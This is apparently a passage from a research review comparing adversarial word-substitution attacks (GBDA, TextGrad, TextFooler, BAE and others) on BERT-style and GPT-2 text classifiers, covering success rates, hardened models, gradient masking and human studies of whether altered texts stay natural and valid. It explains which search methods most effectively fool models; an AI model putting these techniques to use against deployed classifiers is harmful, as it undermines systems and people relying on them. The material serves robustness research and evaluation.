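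GBDA also tends to make the victim more confident in its wrong answers than TextFooler does. On SST-2, Yang, Dan and colleagues found that BERT's average confidence in its wrong answers was 98.8% for GBDA's texts and 78.4% for TextFooler's. On AG News the figures were 95.4% and 59.0%. The order reversed on SNLI, an older relative of MNLI, with 60.0% for GBDA and 68.3% for TextFooler. Where GBDA produces higher confidence, the margin κ is probably the reason, because it makes GBDA continue past the point where the label flips, while TextFooler stops there. Success rates don't capture this difference because they count all wrong answers equally.

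### Comparing searches on the same words

These experiments compare whole attacks, and GBDA differs from TextFooler in its vocabulary, its constraints and its access to the victim as well as in its search. Hou and colleagues come closer to isolating the search. They gave the same method of generating substitutes to TextGrad, to a greedy search and to HotFlip, an attack that uses the victim's gradient to estimate which swap will do the most damage. The table also includes the versions of TextGrad with parts removed. The figures are success rates against BERT in per cent:

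| Task | HotFlip | Greedy | TextGrad, no restarts or sampling | TextGrad, no restarts | Full TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.1 | 87.8 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 93.5 |
| MNLI | 54.4 | 88.2 | 85.4 | 91.9 | 94.1 |
| RTE | 45.5 | 60.7 | 59.0 | 67.4 | 71.9 |
| QNLI | 48.1 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 65.3 | 70.5 |
| AG News | 49.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 68.9 | 74.5 |

The full TextGrad attack, with restarts, beat greedy search on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 14.2 points. It also beat greedy search on all five tasks against RoBERTa and ALBERT, two other BERT variants. Restarts explain part of the gap. Without them, TextGrad still led on four tasks but fell behind on QNLI.

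Gradients alone do not explain the rest. HotFlip uses gradients and does much worse than greedy search on every task. TextGrad also does worse than greedy search on every task, though by a smaller amount, when it no longer computes gradients on randomly sampled texts. In these tests, the advantage over greedy search appears only when the attack repeatedly draws real texts from its distribution and updates the distribution according to how they perform. This is the best available evidence that optimising a distribution is useful, but the distribution tested covers about 50 plausible words per position, so the result doesn't carry over directly to GBDA.

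TextGrad's objective also includes a fluency penalty, which the greedy search lacks. The penalty probably lowers TextGrad's success rate by discouraging some swaps that would help fool the model. If so, the comparison understates the benefit of TextGrad's search. TextGrad's edit limit was also no looser than the greedy search's, because it was based on the number of words but counted every changed token.

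However, a better search does not need gradients. BBA finds substitutes the way TextFooler does but uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which combinations to try, and it beat TextFooler on all five tasks. On AG News it raised the success rate by 15.3 points, from 59.4% to 74.7%. TextGrad gained 14.2 points over greedy search on the same task, and the two attacks' final success rates were within 0.2 points of each other. Greedy search evidently misses many successful combinations on AG News, and both methods find more of them. Zang and colleagues likewise found that swarm search beats greedy search on the same substitute lists.

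TextGrad beat BBA by more on the other tasks, by 7.6 to 11.2 points. BBA took its substitutes from word-vector neighbours and TextGrad took its from a masked language model's predictions, so this gap again mixes the effects of search and vocabulary. The experiments did not include the natural next comparison, running BBA on TextGrad's substitutes.

### Strong attacks without a distribution

The block-sparse attack uses gradients but works on one text at a time, so comparing it with GBDA can show whether a white-box attacker needs to optimise a distribution. Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran this comparison on GPT-2. The block-sparse attack cut accuracy on AG News to 0.4%, against 6.6% for GBDA, and accuracy on Yelp to 1.8%, against 2.9%.

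They report a mixed result on MNLI, but this seems to come from a mistake in labelling. Their table gives the block-sparse attack's results as 3.0 (1.3) and GBDA's as 2.8 (11.0), and says that the figures in brackets are for attacks on the hypothesis. GBDA's figures come from the paper by Guo and colleagues, who list the hypothesis first, so 2.8% is the hypothesis result and 11.0% the premise result. Lined up correctly, the comparison is:

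| Sentence altered | Block-sparse attack | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Premise | 3.0% | 11.0% |

With the correction, the block-sparse attack produces the lower after-attack accuracy in all four comparisons. The correction also fits the other results in Guo and colleagues' paper, where the hypothesis was easier to exploit than the premise for every attack.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues copied GBDA's figures from its paper instead of rerunning the attack. The GPT-2 models had the same accuracy before the attack in both papers, which suggests that they were the same or very similar, but the samples of texts may have differed. The settings also favoured the new attack, because whenever it failed on a text it tried again with looser constraints and a larger learning rate, while GBDA had no second attempt. On the other hand, Sadrizadeh and colleagues counted their attack as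 a failure if its text fell below a similarity threshold, which GBDA did not have to meet.

Even with these reservations, a success rate above 99% on AG News shows that a distribution isn't necessary for a strong white-box attack.

An attack can also optimise a distribution over only some positions. The character-level attack in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* ranks words by gradient and picks 2 to 15 of them. It splits each word into fragments and misspells it by optimising a Gumbel-softmax distribution over the middle fragments alone. It adds a second loss, computed on the most probable fragment at each position, to narrow the gap between mixtures of fragments and real text.

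This attack left BERT with 3.2% accuracy on AG News, close to the 3.5% for GBDA. When it picked the words to replace at random, accuracy rose to 54.2%. TextFooler also lost most of its strength when Jin and colleagues removed its word ranking. For attacks from both families, much of the damage depends on changing the right words, whatever method picks the replacements. GBDA has no separate step for choosing positions, so it has to learn them together with the replacements.

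### Models trained to resist attacks

GBDA's results become much less consistent when developers have trained the victim differently. The simplest case is label smoothing, which teaches a model to be less certain. Instead of aiming for a probability of 1 on the correct label, the model aims for

(1 − α) + α/K,

where K is the number of labels and α sets the strength of the smoothing. Yang, Dan and colleagues used α = 0.45, which gives a target of 77.5% on a task with two labels. The table shows how this changed the success rates on BERT, in per cent:

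| Task | GBDA, ordinary | TextFooler, ordinary | GBDA, smoothed | TextFooler, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 82.9 | 88.9 |
| AG News | 98.6 | 88.3 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| Yelp | 99.9 | 99.3 | 87.0 | 92.9 |
| SNLI | 96.1 | 96.5 | 86.4 | 96.2 |

GBDA led on three of the four tasks before smoothing, and TextFooler led on all four afterwards. On AG News, GBDA went from ten points ahead to almost nine behind. GBDA remained stronger than BAE throughout.

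One likely reason is the way GBDA weighs fooling the model against its penalties. At the smoothed model's confidence of 77.5%, the correct logit leads by only ln(0.775/0.225), or 1.2. At the ordinary model's 98.8%, it leads by about 4.4. Erasing that lead lowers the margin loss by the same amount. With a similarity weight of 50, this offsets a fall in BERTScore of 0.025 on the smoothed model and 0.088 on the ordinary one. Smoothing therefore pushes GBDA towards smaller changes unless the attacker retunes the weights.

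TextFooler has no such trade-off. It compares probabilities only with one another, so on a task with two labels it would choose the same swaps even if every logit gap shrank by the same factor. Its success rate still fell by 7.5 points on SST-2, so smoothing must do more than shrink the gaps. The success rate of SemAttack, another white-box method that optimises a combined objective, fell much further, from 93.6% to 36.2% on Yelp. This larger drop fits the trade-off explanation, but nobody has tested that explanation by retuning GBDA for a smoothed model.

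Hou and colleagues attacked six versions of BERT, each hardened with a different defence. On RTE, GBDA beat TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE, BBA and the greedy control on five of the six, and on two of those five it even beat TextGrad. Against InfoBERT, a defence that limits how much irrelevant information the model keeps, GBDA succeeded on 84.2% of texts and the best word-replacement attack on 72.9%. However, GBDA's texts in that test were less fluent, with perplexity several times higher. On SST-2, GBDA beat all the word-replacement attacks on only one of the six models.

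Its worst result was against ASCC, on SST-2:

| Attack on the ASCC model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GBDA | 27.7% |
| HotFlip | 61.6% |
| TextFooler | 83.5% |
| BBA | 91.7% |
| TextGrad | 92.0% |

TextFooler had a slightly higher success rate against ASCC than against the ordinary BERT, although ASCC would look like an excellent defence if judged by GBDA alone. On RTE, GBDA also did badly against ASCC, with a success rate of 34.7% compared with 55.9% for BERT-Attack.

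Misleading gradients are an obvious possible explanation. Image researchers have long known that a defence can hide a model's weaknesses from gradient-based attacks without removing them, an effect called gradient masking. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested a defence that had worked on images, partly by masking gradients, and found that it made text classifiers only slightly more robust. Its attack used the gradient only to rank words by importance, and the paper suggests that masking hinders attacks that add the gradient to the input but hardly affects attacks that rank words by it. GBDA follows the gradient through 100 updates, so it should be among the attacks more vulnerable to masking.

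General gradient masking doesn't fully explain the ASCC result, because TextGrad also follows gradients and succeeded on 92.0% of texts. TextGrad computes its gradients on real texts, while GBDA computes them on mixtures of word embeddings. According to Yang, Liu and He, ASCC trains a model on combinations of synonyms' embeddings. These are much like the inputs GBDA uses during optimisation, so the model may have learned to classify them correctly while remaining easy to fool with actual words. In that case, the gradients would give GBDA little useful guidance.

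Results for other defences partly support this explanation. PGD-AT trains a model on embeddings shifted in harmful directions, without mixing synonyms, and GBDA fooled the resulting model on 83.9% of SST-2 texts, the highest rate of any attack except TextGrad. But FreeLB trains in a similar way, and GBDA fooled that model on only 67.4% of texts, compared with TextFooler's 72.0%. Recording the ASCC model's answers to GBDA's final mixtures and to the texts drawn from them would test the explanation directly. If the model classifies the mixtures correctly, the training on combinations is probably responsible. If it misclassifies the mixtures but classifies the drawn texts correctly, the attack fails in the step from mixtures to words.

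Yang, Liu and He tested two further defences. Flooding-X keeps the training loss from falling to zero, which should make a model less certain, much as label smoothing does. Their own method, FAT, shifts the embeddings during training with a single gradient step. The table gives BERT's after-attack accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Task and defence | GBDA | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
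|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Flooding-X | 40.0 | 32.3 | 40.5 |
| IMDB, FAT | 46.8 | 55.1 | 70.8 |
| AG News, Flooding-X | 16.3 | 27.4 | 42.4 |
| AG News, FAT | 26.5 | 48.0 | 62.3 |
| QNLI, Flooding-X | 47.8 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| QNLI, FAT | 42.3 | 33.0 | 48.3 |

GBDA was the strongest of the three attacks on AG News under both defences and on IMDB under FAT, and BERT-Attack was the strongest in the other three cases. On IMDB, Flooding-X raised accuracy under GBDA from 0.4% to 40.0%, but by only 12 points under BERT-Attack and 16 under TextFooler. Neither family of attack was reliably stronger, so a developer who tested a hardened model with only one could considerably overestimate its robustness.

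### A test that would settle the question

The reruns of GBDA on text classifiers date from 2022 to 2024, and more recent tests tend to leave it out. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) tests a defence against TextFooler, PWWS, a genetic attack and swarm search. *RTD-Guard* and *WADBERT*, both from 2026, also test their methods without GBDA. These papers show which attacks researchers still find convenient, but not whether GBDA is stronger.

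A controlled test would vary only the search method. Each attack would run against the same copies of the victim model on the same texts, with the same substitutes at each position. GBDA can use a fixed list if the attacker sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. All the attacks would have the same limit on changed words, which GBDA could meet by discarding any draw that exceeds it. They would also need the same amount of computation, including backward passes, and the same number of final texts to choose from.

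The experiment could then compare five searches:

1. Greedy search.
2. Bayesian optimisation, as in BBA.
3. Gradient steps on a single text, as in the block-sparse attack.
4. A distribution optimised on mixtures, as in GBDA.
5. A distribution optimised on sampled texts, as in TextGrad.

If both distributional searches did best, the distribution itself would explain their advantage. If only the one with sampled texts did best, GBDA's mixtures would be its weakness. If Bayesian optimisation did as well as the distributional searches, using a distribution would be one of several ways to avoid the mistakes of a greedy search. Running GBDA again with its full vocabulary and the same limit on edits would measure how much the extra words contribute.

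The test would have to cover several limits on how many words can be changed, because an attack that is more successful at 25% may be less successful at 5%. It should include hardened models, with the penalty weights retuned for each one. It would also need enough texts to detect small differences. With success rates near 90% and two independent samples of 1,000 texts, the difference between the rates is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way, which is more than many of the gaps reported so far. Running every attack on the same texts and comparing the outcomes text by text would reduce this uncertainty. People would also have to label the altered texts, so that changes to the correct answer aren't counted as successful attacks.

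## Do human readers find the altered texts natural?

People can usually spot GBDA's texts, about as often as they spot those of BAE, a word-replacement attack. The only human test of GBDA's naturalness found so far comes from the paper that introduced it. Guo and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker needed more than 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate above 98% and correct answers to three simple practice examples. In the ten-second test, they had to tell an unaltered Yelp snippet from one that GBDA or BAE had altered to fool BERT. They identified BAE's texts 78.04% of the time and GBDA's 76.06%, where guessing would give 50%.

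### Is a gap of two points reliable?

The gap is small enough to be chance. With n independent judgements per attack, its standard error is

√[(0.7804 × 0.2196 + 0.7606 × 0.2394) / n].

Guo and colleagues mention "more than 3000 samples" but don't say whether this is the total or the number per attack, so the table covers both readings. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two attacks were equally easy to spot.

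| Judgements per attack | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1.5 points | 1.3 | 20% |
| 3,000 | 1.1 points | 1.8 | 7% |

Neither gap reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Reaching it would take about 3,500 judgements per attack. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one worker usually judges many texts and those answers are not independent.

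Both rates are far above chance. If workers guess whenever they don't recognise the altered text, a detection rate of d means they recognised a share 2d − 1 of the texts. By this estimate, workers recognised 56% of BAE's texts and 52% of GBDA's in ten seconds.

The test better supports the narrower claim that GBDA is stronger without being easier to spot. But the workers saw texts from only one of the three word-replacement attacks, BAE, which was the weakest on Yelp. BERT-Attack and TextFooler came much closer to GBDA in strength. The workers also didn't label the texts, so the test can't show how many of GBDA's texts were still valid.

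### How often readers suspect word swaps

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a broader study, though it included no distributional attack. They used nine word-replacement attacks to fool DistilBERT classifiers trained on IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, and kept only texts of at most 50 words. Of the 378 participants, 200 came from the recruitment site Prolific and the rest from LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. Each participant judged five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time. Participants then saw four more altered texts, tried to find a stated number of changed words in each, and compared each text with its original.

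Readers suspected computer alteration in 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. They labeled 28.1% of the altered texts differently from the dataset, compared with 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. In the texts they suspected, readers found 45.3% of the changed words without help and 52.4% when they knew how many words had changed.

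The attacks differed widely. In this table, clarity and preserved meaning are average ratings from 1 to 4, and higher is better:

| Attack | Original label kept | Suspected | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
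| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| Swarm search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| Unaltered originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

FGA and IGA are later versions of the 2018 genetic attack, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack from the same year. Readers made between 88 and 233 judgements per attack in the first part of the study, so gaps of less than about ten points between attacks are uncertain. FGA's low suspicion rate may also be partly due to its limit on edits, since readers were more suspicious of texts with more changes. FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of a text's words, while texts from other attacks had up to 40% changed.

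The source of the substitute words seems to matter more for validity. FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler use word vectors built for finding synonyms, and they are the four attacks whose texts readers labelled about as accurately as the originals. BAE and CLARE use a masked language model, and readers kept the original label for little more than half of their texts, close to random guessing between two labels. This is probably because such a model can suggest antonyms.

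Guo and colleagues compared GBDA with BAE, which is among the least suspicious of the word-replacement attacks, so its naturalness is harder to match than that of most others. But BAE is also one of the worst at preserving labels, and Guo and colleagues did not measure label preservation. GBDA could have the same weakness because its penalties also come from a language model. Its change from "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" suggests that it might.

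Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and did not suspect 39.7% of being altered. They don't report how many texts were both valid and natural, but these totals put the share between 11.5% and 39.7%. The range is 4.8% to 49.4% for BAE and 24.4% to 38.5% for TextFooler.

### Unclear meaning and bad grammar

Readers were much more suspicious of altered texts that were harder to understand. They suspected 86.8% of those whose meaning they rated "not clear", 75.7% of those rated "barely clear", 56.7% of those rated "almost clear" and 25.5% of those rated "very clear". The last figure is close to the 21.4% for original texts, so an attack that kept its texts completely clear might escape most suspicion.

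Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar does not have this effect. They report, with surprise, that readers suspected only 44.6% of the texts in which they saw grammar errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none. These figures may be reversed, because a "yes" on the questionnaire meant that the text respected grammar rules, but the researchers treat it as a report of errors.

Other results in the paper also make sense if "yes" meant good grammar. When readers judged texts alone, BERT-Attack appeared to have the fewest grammar errors and CLARE the most. When readers compared the texts with their originals, the order reversed. They said that BERT-Attack had added errors to 55.4% of texts and CLARE to 16.4%. Across the nine attacks, the two measures have a correlation of −0.91, which would be very odd if both counted errors. Readers also seemed to report fewer errors in texts with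 more changed words, while an automatic grammar checker found more. If "yes" did mean good grammar, then bad grammar does go with suspicion, though less strongly than unclear meaning does.

The overall suspicion rate also depends on which texts the study chose. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to cover light and heavy edits evenly, and 63% of the judgements in the first part concerned texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. Attacks often change far fewer words; in Li, Ma and colleagues' tests, BERT-Attack changed about 4% of the words in Yelp and IMDB reviews. The 60.3% figure therefore applies to short texts with many changes, and readers might suspect fewer long reviews with few changes.

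### When people choose the substitutes

If heuristic attacks produce awkward texts because they search badly, a person who knows the language should be able to choose better words. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), with 43 crowd workers and 170 IMDB reviews. The workers replaced single words to fool RoBERTa, and could see which words influenced it most and how each change affected its prediction. They fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they could use any words, but on 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

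The researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews. Separate groups of 120 people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the texts on five-point scales, with three or four people rating each text on average. The last two columns cover only successful attacks, and the naturalness figures also leave out texts whose sentiment had changed:

| Who chose the words | Fooled the model | Sentiment kept | Fall in naturalness |
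|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 |
| FGA | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 |
| Swarm search | 100% | 82% | 0.17 |

Texts altered by people kept the original sentiment least often, and they were not significantly more or less natural than those from any automatic attack. Among the automatic attacks, TextFooler's texts lost significantly more naturalness than those from FGA or swarm search. Naturalness tended to fall as the share of changed words rose (correlation −0.31).

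This suggests that the task itself is part of the problem, because few single-word swaps may both fool a model and read naturally. GBDA also only replaces tokens, so a better search would not remove that limit. The comparison is not quite fair to the human participants, though, because their successful attempts took an average of 11 queries, while TextFooler used 515 and swarm search about 141,000.

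Word replacement did much better here than in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. TextFooler fooled the model on almost every review, and 93% of those texts kept their sentiment. Text length probably explains much of the difference. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses its meaning. Raters still gave the altered review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was so critical. A ten-word sentence might not contain enough other evidence for readers to recover the original opinion.

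### Readers' labels for gradient attacks

Hou and colleagues report a small validity test in the appendix to their TextGrad paper. They took 100 SST-2 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had altered successfully, mixed the 200 altered versions, and asked four people to label each one as positive or negative. The labels matched the originals for 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE's.

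Hou and colleagues describe TextGrad's quality as slightly better, but the gap is only about one standard error, even if all 400 labels per attack were independent. More importantly, both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing. Readers agreed with the victim model's supposedly wrong answer more often than with the original label, so most of these texts were not adversarial examples. If the same share of all TextGrad's successes on SST-2 were valid, its success rate would fall from 93.5% to about 41%.

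The test did not include GBDA, and the annotators did not rate naturalness. They also did not label the original sentences, so some of the disagreement could come from sentences that were already ambiguous. But ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 43.5%, because readers in the T-PGD study agreed with the label on 92% of unaltered SST-2 sentences.

### Why the attack papers report better results

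The papers that introduced the main word-replacement attacks usually included human tests with very few participants. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler's test had two participants, the tests of BAE, BERT-Attack and swarm search had three each, and CLARE's had five.

For each of two tasks, Li, Ma and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 original texts and 100 altered by BERT-Attack. On IMDB, the majority label was correct for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones, and the average grammar score fell only from 3.9 to 3.7 out of 5. With so few texts, the six-point drop is consistent with a true drop of anywhere from zero to 15 points. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, a clear loss of validity. The researchers explain that the two sentences in an MNLI example share many words, so changing those words makes it harder to judge how the sentences relate.

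*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared TextFooler with its own attack, which inserts phrases instead of replacing words. Three crowd workers judged each of 200 texts per task. On IMDB, the average naturalness score fell only from 2.69 out of 3 for the originals to 2.57 for TextFooler's texts. The workers' majority label was correct for 88.0% of the originals and 84.0% of TextFooler's texts. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the figures were 85.0% and 71.5%. In one text, TextFooler changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

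*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced HydraText, an evolutionary search designed to fool the model with few edits and little change in meaning. Five film fans judged texts from Rotten Tomatoes, scoring naturalness from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written). HydraText kept the original label on 77.78% of texts and scored 3.59 for naturalness, compared with 66.67% and 3.18 for swarm search and 62.96% and 2.96 for GADe, a genetic attack that uses only the victim model's labels. The paper mentions 400 altered texts, but the three percentages equal 21, 18 and 17 out of 27, so they could come from as few as 27 texts per attack. HydraText's lead over swarm search would then be only three texts.

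The results for the same attack vary a great deal between studies. This table shows the percentage of altered texts for which readers kept the original label:

| Attack | Texts of up to 50 words, Dyrmishi and colleagues | IMDB reviews, Mozes and colleagues | Another study |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 93 | 84.0 (IMDB, Shao and colleagues) |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | – | 85 (IMDB, Li, Ma and colleagues) |
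| Swarm search | 63.5 | 82 | 66.7 (Rotten Tomatoes, Liu and colleagues) |
| BAE | 55.4 | 82 | 39.8 (SST-2, Hou and colleagues) |

For BAE the range is more than 40 points, far more than most differences between attacks in any one study. The lowest figures come from short texts, where one word carries more of the meaning. The figures also depend on how a study combines its readers' answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted each answer separately, while most of the small studies used a majority vote. If each of three readers independently gave the original label 72% of the time, the majority would give it 81% of the time. Voting removes careless mistakes, but it also hides cases where some readers misunderstood the text.

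The studies also measured different things. In most of the attack papers, people graded grammar or similarity of meaning, and a text can score well on both and still seem odd. Dyrmishi and colleagues told readers that a computer might have replaced some words, which probably made them more suspicious than people reading reviews online. The warning cannot explain the whole result, because the same readers suspected only 21.4% of the original texts.

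### Human and model judges since 2025

Newer studies still use small groups of people, and some use language models as judges. *Q-FAKER* (2025) introduces an attack that generates text without querying the victim model. Four people labeled its texts and rated their meaning and naturalness, and ChatGPT served as another judge. The paper cites arguments that such language models can be more reliable than human annotators.

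*LBA* used GPT-4o to judge texts from five word-replacement attacks that use only the victim model's output labels. GPT-4o rated 61% to 66% of the altered film-review extracts as consistent in meaning with the originals and 28% to 38% as fluent. For news items altered by three of those attacks, it rated 76% to 82% as consistent in meaning but only 10% to 14% as fluent. These fluency rates need a baseline from unaltered texts, because GPT-4o might also rate many unaltered news items as not fluent.

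Some evidence from computer code suggests that a model can stand in for human readers. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) had GPT-4 rate the naturalness of programs in which an attack had renamed variables and functions. The paper reports that GPT-4 and human evaluators agreed, and that the renamed programs often looked unnatural. The claim of agreement rests partly on Mann-Whitney tests, which detect differences between groups of scores and do not directly measure agreement between judges. People may also notice different things in code than in film reviews.

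Two studies with human readers were more favourable to altered text. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Readers with experience of academic writing found synonym swaps difficult to detect, even when they knew about the attack. A few swaps in a long technical paper may be less noticeable than several in a short review. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) gave 244 people a summary of events and asked how realistic deceptive statements about them were. They found the modified statements as realistic as the unmodified ones. However, they were judging whether each statement fitted the summary, which a machine-sounding statement could still do.

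*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) studied natural edits to reading comprehension passages, such as copy-editing, that happened to make a model answer a question wrongly. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, found that people could still identify the correct answer in 86% of 210 such cases. The task is too different for a direct comparison with sentiment attacks, but the result shows that a text can fool a model and remain valid without anyone searching for the most damaging words.

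### The missing study

A proper test of the claim would show readers texts that GBDA, TextGrad, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE made from the same originals. The researchers would first adjust the five attacks to reduce the victim model's accuracy to the same level, so that no attack could seem more natural just because it was weaker. Each reader would see only one version of each text, label it, say whether a computer had altered it and rate its clarity.

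The study would need unaltered texts to measure how often readers wrongly suspect that a text was altered. It would also need texts with the same number of ordinary synonym swaps, chosen without trying to fool the model. If readers suspected these as often as the adversarial texts, word replacement itself would be the problem, and a better search could do little about it. Using both single sentences and full reviews would show how much the results depend on length.

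The main result would be the share of all attacked texts that fool the model, keep their label and do not make readers suspicious. If suspicion rates are near 60%, about 1,500 independent answers per attack would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two attacks. If each reader judged ten texts, the five attacks alone would require about 750 people, twice as many as Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited. Reliably detecting a gap as small as the one between GBDA and BAE would take about 7,000 answers per attack.

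## Do automatic scores show that meaning and fluency are kept?

Few studies of distributional attacks have asked people to read the altered texts, so the evidence for GBDA's quality is mostly cosine similarity and perplexity. On both scores, GBDA usually does better than TextFooler and worse than BAE. Neither score shows whether a text still has its original label, and some of the examples that the attack papers print as successes probably no longer have it.

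### Cosine similarity

Guo and colleagues report the average similarity between original and altered texts, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. The victim is BERT in every column:

| Task | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, transfer | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Yelp | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| IMDB | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
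| MNLI, hypothesis altered | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| MNLI, premise altered | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the transfer test, GBDA scores higher than BERT-Attack and TextFooler but lower than BAE in every row. When it can use BERT's gradients, it also scores higher than BAE on AG News, Yelp and IMDB, while leaving BERT with much lower accuracy. This is the best automatic evidence for the claim that distributional attacks are both stronger and more natural.

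BAE's averages may make it look better than it is. If they cover only texts that fooled BERT, they leave out more of the difficult ones, because BAE failed more often. The original BAE also required a similarity of at least 0.8, but the version tested here averages 0.75 on AG News, so it either used a looser limit or measured similarity differently.

Every attack gets its highest similarity score on IMDB, which has the longest texts. Replacing one word barely changes the vector of a 200-word review, even if that word reverses the reviewer's verdict, so an attack that scores 0.92 on IMDB hasn't necessarily preserved meaning better than one that scores 0.80 on AG News.

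The block-sparse attack lowered GPT-2's accuracy more than GBDA did, but its similarity scores are equal or lower. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report 0.87 on both AG News and Yelp, compared with 0.90 and 0.94 for GBDA. On MNLI, once the labelling mistake is corrected, the two attacks tie at 0.82 for the hypothesis, and GBDA leads by 0.88 to 0.85 for the premise. Because the stronger attack also strays further from the original texts, these scores alone can't show which attack has the better search.

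### Perplexity

Hou and colleagues measured the perplexity of texts that fooled BERT, using a large version of GPT-2. Lower is more fluent:

| Task | GBDA | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 314 | 431 | 411 | 287 | 266 |
| MNLI | 290 | 320 | 235 | 196 | 193 |
| RTE | 471 | 402 | 329 | 240 | 203 |
| QNLI | 1,473 | 400 | 384 | 324 | 298 |
| AG News | 457 | 487 | 561 | 519 | 303 |

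GBDA beats TextFooler on three tasks, BERT-Attack on two and BAE only on AG News. TextGrad has the lowest figure on all five tasks, although it gets some help from using another version of GPT-2 to choose its final text.

GBDA's mean perplexity on QNLI, 1,473, is unusually high, but a few badly garbled texts could produce it because perplexity has no upper limit. If nine texts in ten had a perplexity of 324, like BAE's average, and the tenth had one of about 11,800, the mean would be the same. A median would show whether GBDA's texts are usually this bad, but Hou and colleagues report only one figure per task.

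Hou and colleagues may also have made GBDA's texts less fluent, though closer to the originals, by using a similarity weight of 200 on RTE, QNLI and AG News while leaving the fluency weight at 1. With a similarity weight of 200, a drop of 0.01 in BERTScore adds two units to the loss, as much as a sevenfold rise in perplexity. With a weight of 50, the same drop adds only as much as a 65% rise, approximately.

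GBDA's fluency varied even more on hardened models. On RTE, the perplexity of its texts ranged from 474 to 1,461 across six defences, while BAE's stayed between 200 and 294. On SST-2, however, GBDA's texts were slightly to moderately more fluent than BAE's under three of the six defences.

Hou and colleagues' table has no row for unaltered texts, so it doesn't show how much any attack reduced fluency. Low perplexity also doesn't imply that a text kept its meaning. TextGrad's SST-2 texts had the lowest perplexity, yet readers gave the original label to fewer than half of those sampled.

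### Was the model wrong?

If an edit changed the correct answer, the victim may simply have noticed. The attack papers print enough examples to check some cases by hand:

| Attack | Edit | Victim's answer | Has the correct label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" | contradiction to implication | Probably |
| GBDA | "isn't a fair representation" to "isn also a fair representation" | contradiction to neither | Unclear |
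| GBDA | talks with "Turkey" to talks with "Barcelona", with one other change | world to business | Probably not |
| Block-sparse | "0 for food quality" to "1 for food quality" | negative to positive | No |
| Block-sparse | "Most rock concerts" to "Many rock concerts" | neither to implication | Arguably |
| TextFooler | "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" | negative to positive | Arguably |
| TextFooler | "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike", with one other change | positive to negative | Yes |

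In the first example, the premise says that pesticide concentrations in water should not exceed the US environmental agency's criteria values where these are available. The original hypothesis, that no value has been assigned, contradicts this. The altered hypothesis, that there is "varying assigned value", is clumsy but fits a premise that mentions several values. A careful reader could reasonably conclude that the premise implies it, so BERT's answer is probably correct, although GBDA's scoring counts it as a mistake.

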